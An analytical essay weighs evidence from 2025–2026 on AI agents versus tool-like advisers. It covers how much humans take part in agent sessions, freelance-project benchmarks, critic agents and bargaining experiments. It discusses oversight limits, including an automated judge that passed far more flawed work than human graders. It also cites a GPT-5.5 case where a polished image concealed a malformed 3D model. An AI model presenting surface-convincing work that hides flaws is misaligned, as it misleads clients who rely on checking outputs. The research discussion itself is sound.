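Interrupting an agent is a good substitute for approving its actions only if people can undo the damage. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in some way in about 73% of the actions, but this share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Claude itself made these classifications, often unable to tell whether a trade was real or part of a test,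 so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

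This is very close to the division Drexler described, in which people keep the strategy and machines take over the tactics. It also fits Gwern's view, because people no longer take part in most individual actions. A typical session has about four user messages, which set off roughly 40 actions.

Users' knowledge still affects the results. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task succeeded 15% of the time, counting only successes backed by hard evidence such as passing tests. For users of at least intermediate skill the figure was 28% to 33%, even when Anthropic compared sessions involving the same kind of work at a similar estimated value. Each message from an expert also led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. In advanced chess, the human players' judgement eventually stopped helping, but programming hadn't reached that point by April 2026, at least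 in sessions where a person was present. The study left out automated use with no person present, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of the total.

### Freelance projects without supervision

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured what agents could do without the human help they get in a coding session. It used 240 real freelance projects, bought or commissioned by the researchers, ranging from architecture and product design to video and data analysis. Each came with a written brief, the input files and the work a professional had delivered. Half the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours.

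An agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work alone. Human graders compare its work with the professional's version, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on the index by mid-2026. The center, which had helped create the index, had changed much besides the model. Agents now worked on a computer with over 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours per project. Each had a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first kept revising until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out.

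In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, more than sixteen times the first result, from just over a year earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 21.3% for the company's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These results are strong evidence that agents can now carry out long jobs without a person approving each step. They are weaker evidence that agents outperform tools, because the index compares an agent with a professional, not with a professional advised by the same model. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required interaction with people. Clients on such projects may only discover what they want by seeing early versions, so the index omits the kind of work where human direction probably helps most.

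The agent's freedom is also limited. It can act freely on its own computer, but the client can refuse to use the result. For example, a client can reject a ring design before anyone makes the ring, or a floor plan before anyone builds the room. So from the client's side, an agent on the index does what Karnofsky wanted from a tool, though the client now approves the finished work instead of each step.

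Whether that protects anyone depends on how well the client can check the work. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have missed the flaw.

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human graders with an automated judge. It adjusted the judge to agree with people about older agents, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.25%. The center thinks this happened because judging requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. This is a problem for Drexler's plan to have AI critics look for flaws in AI proposals, at least where the critics share the weaknesses of the systems they check. Critics still helped during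 the work by prompting revisions that improved the results.

Success on the index doesn't mean that an agent can do a job, either. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### The same model as adviser and as agent

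The share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026. People may have chosen agents for their autonomy, or because the newest models came in that form. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to give people the same model both as an adviser and as an agent.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) uses a bargaining game. Three players hold chips of different colours, and each colour is worth a different amount to each player, so a trade can leave both sides better off. On every turn one player offers a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the others privately accept or decline.

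The 243 participants played three games each, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a different role each time. As an adviser, it recommended a move, which the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already chosen. As a delegate, it made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. Players could also choose to play without the AI on any turn.

Zhu and colleagues scored each group by its share of the largest total gain the three players could have made. Groups without AI in an earlier study of the same game reached 53.7%. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. Zhu and colleagues call the delegate's gain significant in their abstract, but it isn't significant after correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.10).

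They attribute the difference to people ignoring or changing good advice. Their figures only partly support this. Accepted offers that players made with the adviser's help created an average joint gain of 3.20, close to the delegate's 3.29, and there were almost as many of them. The larger difference was in the offers that players wrote themselves, which created 3.11 in games with delegates and 2.68 in games with advisers. Delegates improved trades they had no part in, perhaps because players learned from seeing better offers.

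A time limit also worked against the adviser. Players had 60 seconds per turn and the model took more than ten to answer, so they had under 50 seconds to read its advice, decide and send an offer. The delegate moved without waiting for a player to decide. Financial traders work under such pressure, but someone planning a merger doesn't, and the experiment didn't measure how much of the delegate's advantage would remain if people had time to think.

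When Zhu and colleagues asked people which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% picked the adviser and 19% the delegate. This is some evidence against Gwern's claim that people will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse. But nobody had told the participants that the AI played better than people, and only a small bonus was at stake. A firm that lost money every time it overruled its software might start delegating decisions to it, or might go out of business.

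The delegate games also offer weak evidence that people contributed to the result. The added 8.4 points bring those groups to about 62%, while the program scored 59.5% when it played all three seats in simulation. The difference is well within the margin of error, but groups in which people chose when to delegate did at least roughly as well as the program alone.

In spring 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison in programming. Twenty students worked for 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 40 minutes with a coding agent called OpenHands, on the same type of task. With the agent, they got 35% more of the work right and spent about half as much of their own time. They did better with the agent even though none of them had used a coding agent before and all of them used Copilot every week.

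The models were similar but not identical, since OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Copilot users could choose among several. Much of the saving came from the agent setting up the software and finding its own errors, which it could do because it could run the code. An adviser that can only display text has to wait for someone else to run the code and report the result. This is an advantage of acting, but the agent can get it on an isolated computer where a mistake harms nobody.

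Chen and colleagues picked tasks that existing agents had failed to solve alone, and students working with OpenHands solved some of them. But the students understood less of what the agent had done, which makes it harder for people to keep contributing as the tasks grow.

Using a better model can matter as much as giving a model more autonomy. The evaluation group METR gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot, but the saving is close to what Chen and colleagues saw when they replaced a copilot with an agent. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be compared exactly. The growth of agents since 2025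 is therefore poor evidence about autonomy, because companies were releasing better models at the same time.

### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's successors to AlphaGo differ from the coding agents. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search to look for mathematical proofs instead of moves. AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs.

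*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a loop with two main parts. A language model modifies some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator scores the results. The best ones join the collection of programs that the model draws on in the next round. Improvements accumulate in this collection, whereas AlphaGo Zero stored them in its network.

The user usually supplies the evaluator, the program that scores AlphaEvolve's candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a project to speed up calculations on encrypted data on Google's own chips. A programmer started the process by supplying instructions, working code and an evaluator. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other uses of AlphaEvolve, including scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits.

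For users, the hard part can be writing down what they want. DeepMind had to settle the scoring rule for Go only once. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent months refining their requests, as they discovered constraints they hadn't thought to state and scores that led to invalid solutions.

The table compares these systems with the agents described above.

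| System | Task | What judges the result | Who chooses the problem | When the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Prove a formal statement | A proof-checking program | People, such as the organisers of a mathematics contest | When the checker accepts a proof or the time runs out |
| AlphaEvolve | Improve a program | A scoring program, usually from the user | The user | When the user decides to stop |
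| Agent on the Remote Labor Index in 2026 | Complete a freelance project | A critic agent, then human graders | Whoever wrote the brief | When the critic is satisfied or the budget or time runs out |
| Claude Code | Whatever the user asks for | The user, often with the help of tests | The user | When the user has no more instructions |

AlphaProof is the most tightly bounded of the four, because its task ends when the checker accepts a proof. AlphaEvolve has no such natural end, because there is usually no way to tell that a program is the best possible, so someone has to decide when to stop the search. Both systems return something that people can inspect before using it. They act freely during the search and are tools in Karnofsky's sense once it is over, which supports Drexler's view that people can use the methods behind AlphaGo without letting a system act freely in the world.

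That support applies only to problems whose solutions a computer can score. Nobody has written a program that can score how good a foreign policy is, and even a floor plan seems to need a human judge.

### Why both sides can claim the results

In 2025 and 2026, agents mostly did bounded work for clients, such as fixing a program or completing a freelance project. As with self-driving cars, Gwern can count these systems as agents and Drexler can count them as services, so their success can't show who was right.

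The evidence is more informative about whether people would build many specialised services or one general system. In 2024, AlphaProof helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a version of Gemini, which also answers everyday questions and writes code, reached gold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's general model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. Ngo had predicted that shared abilities would favour combining services, and he seems to have been right in mathematics and programming.

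Ngo had also asked who would coordinate the services. One answer now is a general model. Anthropic found in testing that Fable 5.2 could run engineering work for days while directing hundreds of other agents, sometimes more than a thousand. A person still sets the overall job, but the model uses its broad knowledge to decide how to divide the work, rather than following a fixed schedule as AlphaGo Zero did.

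It is less certain how long people will keep that role. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a planning decision, which people still mostly made themselves in the coding sessions. If people start delegating these decisions as readily as they now delegate the choice of commands, Drexler's expectation that people will keep deciding strategy would fail first in the field where agents are most advanced.
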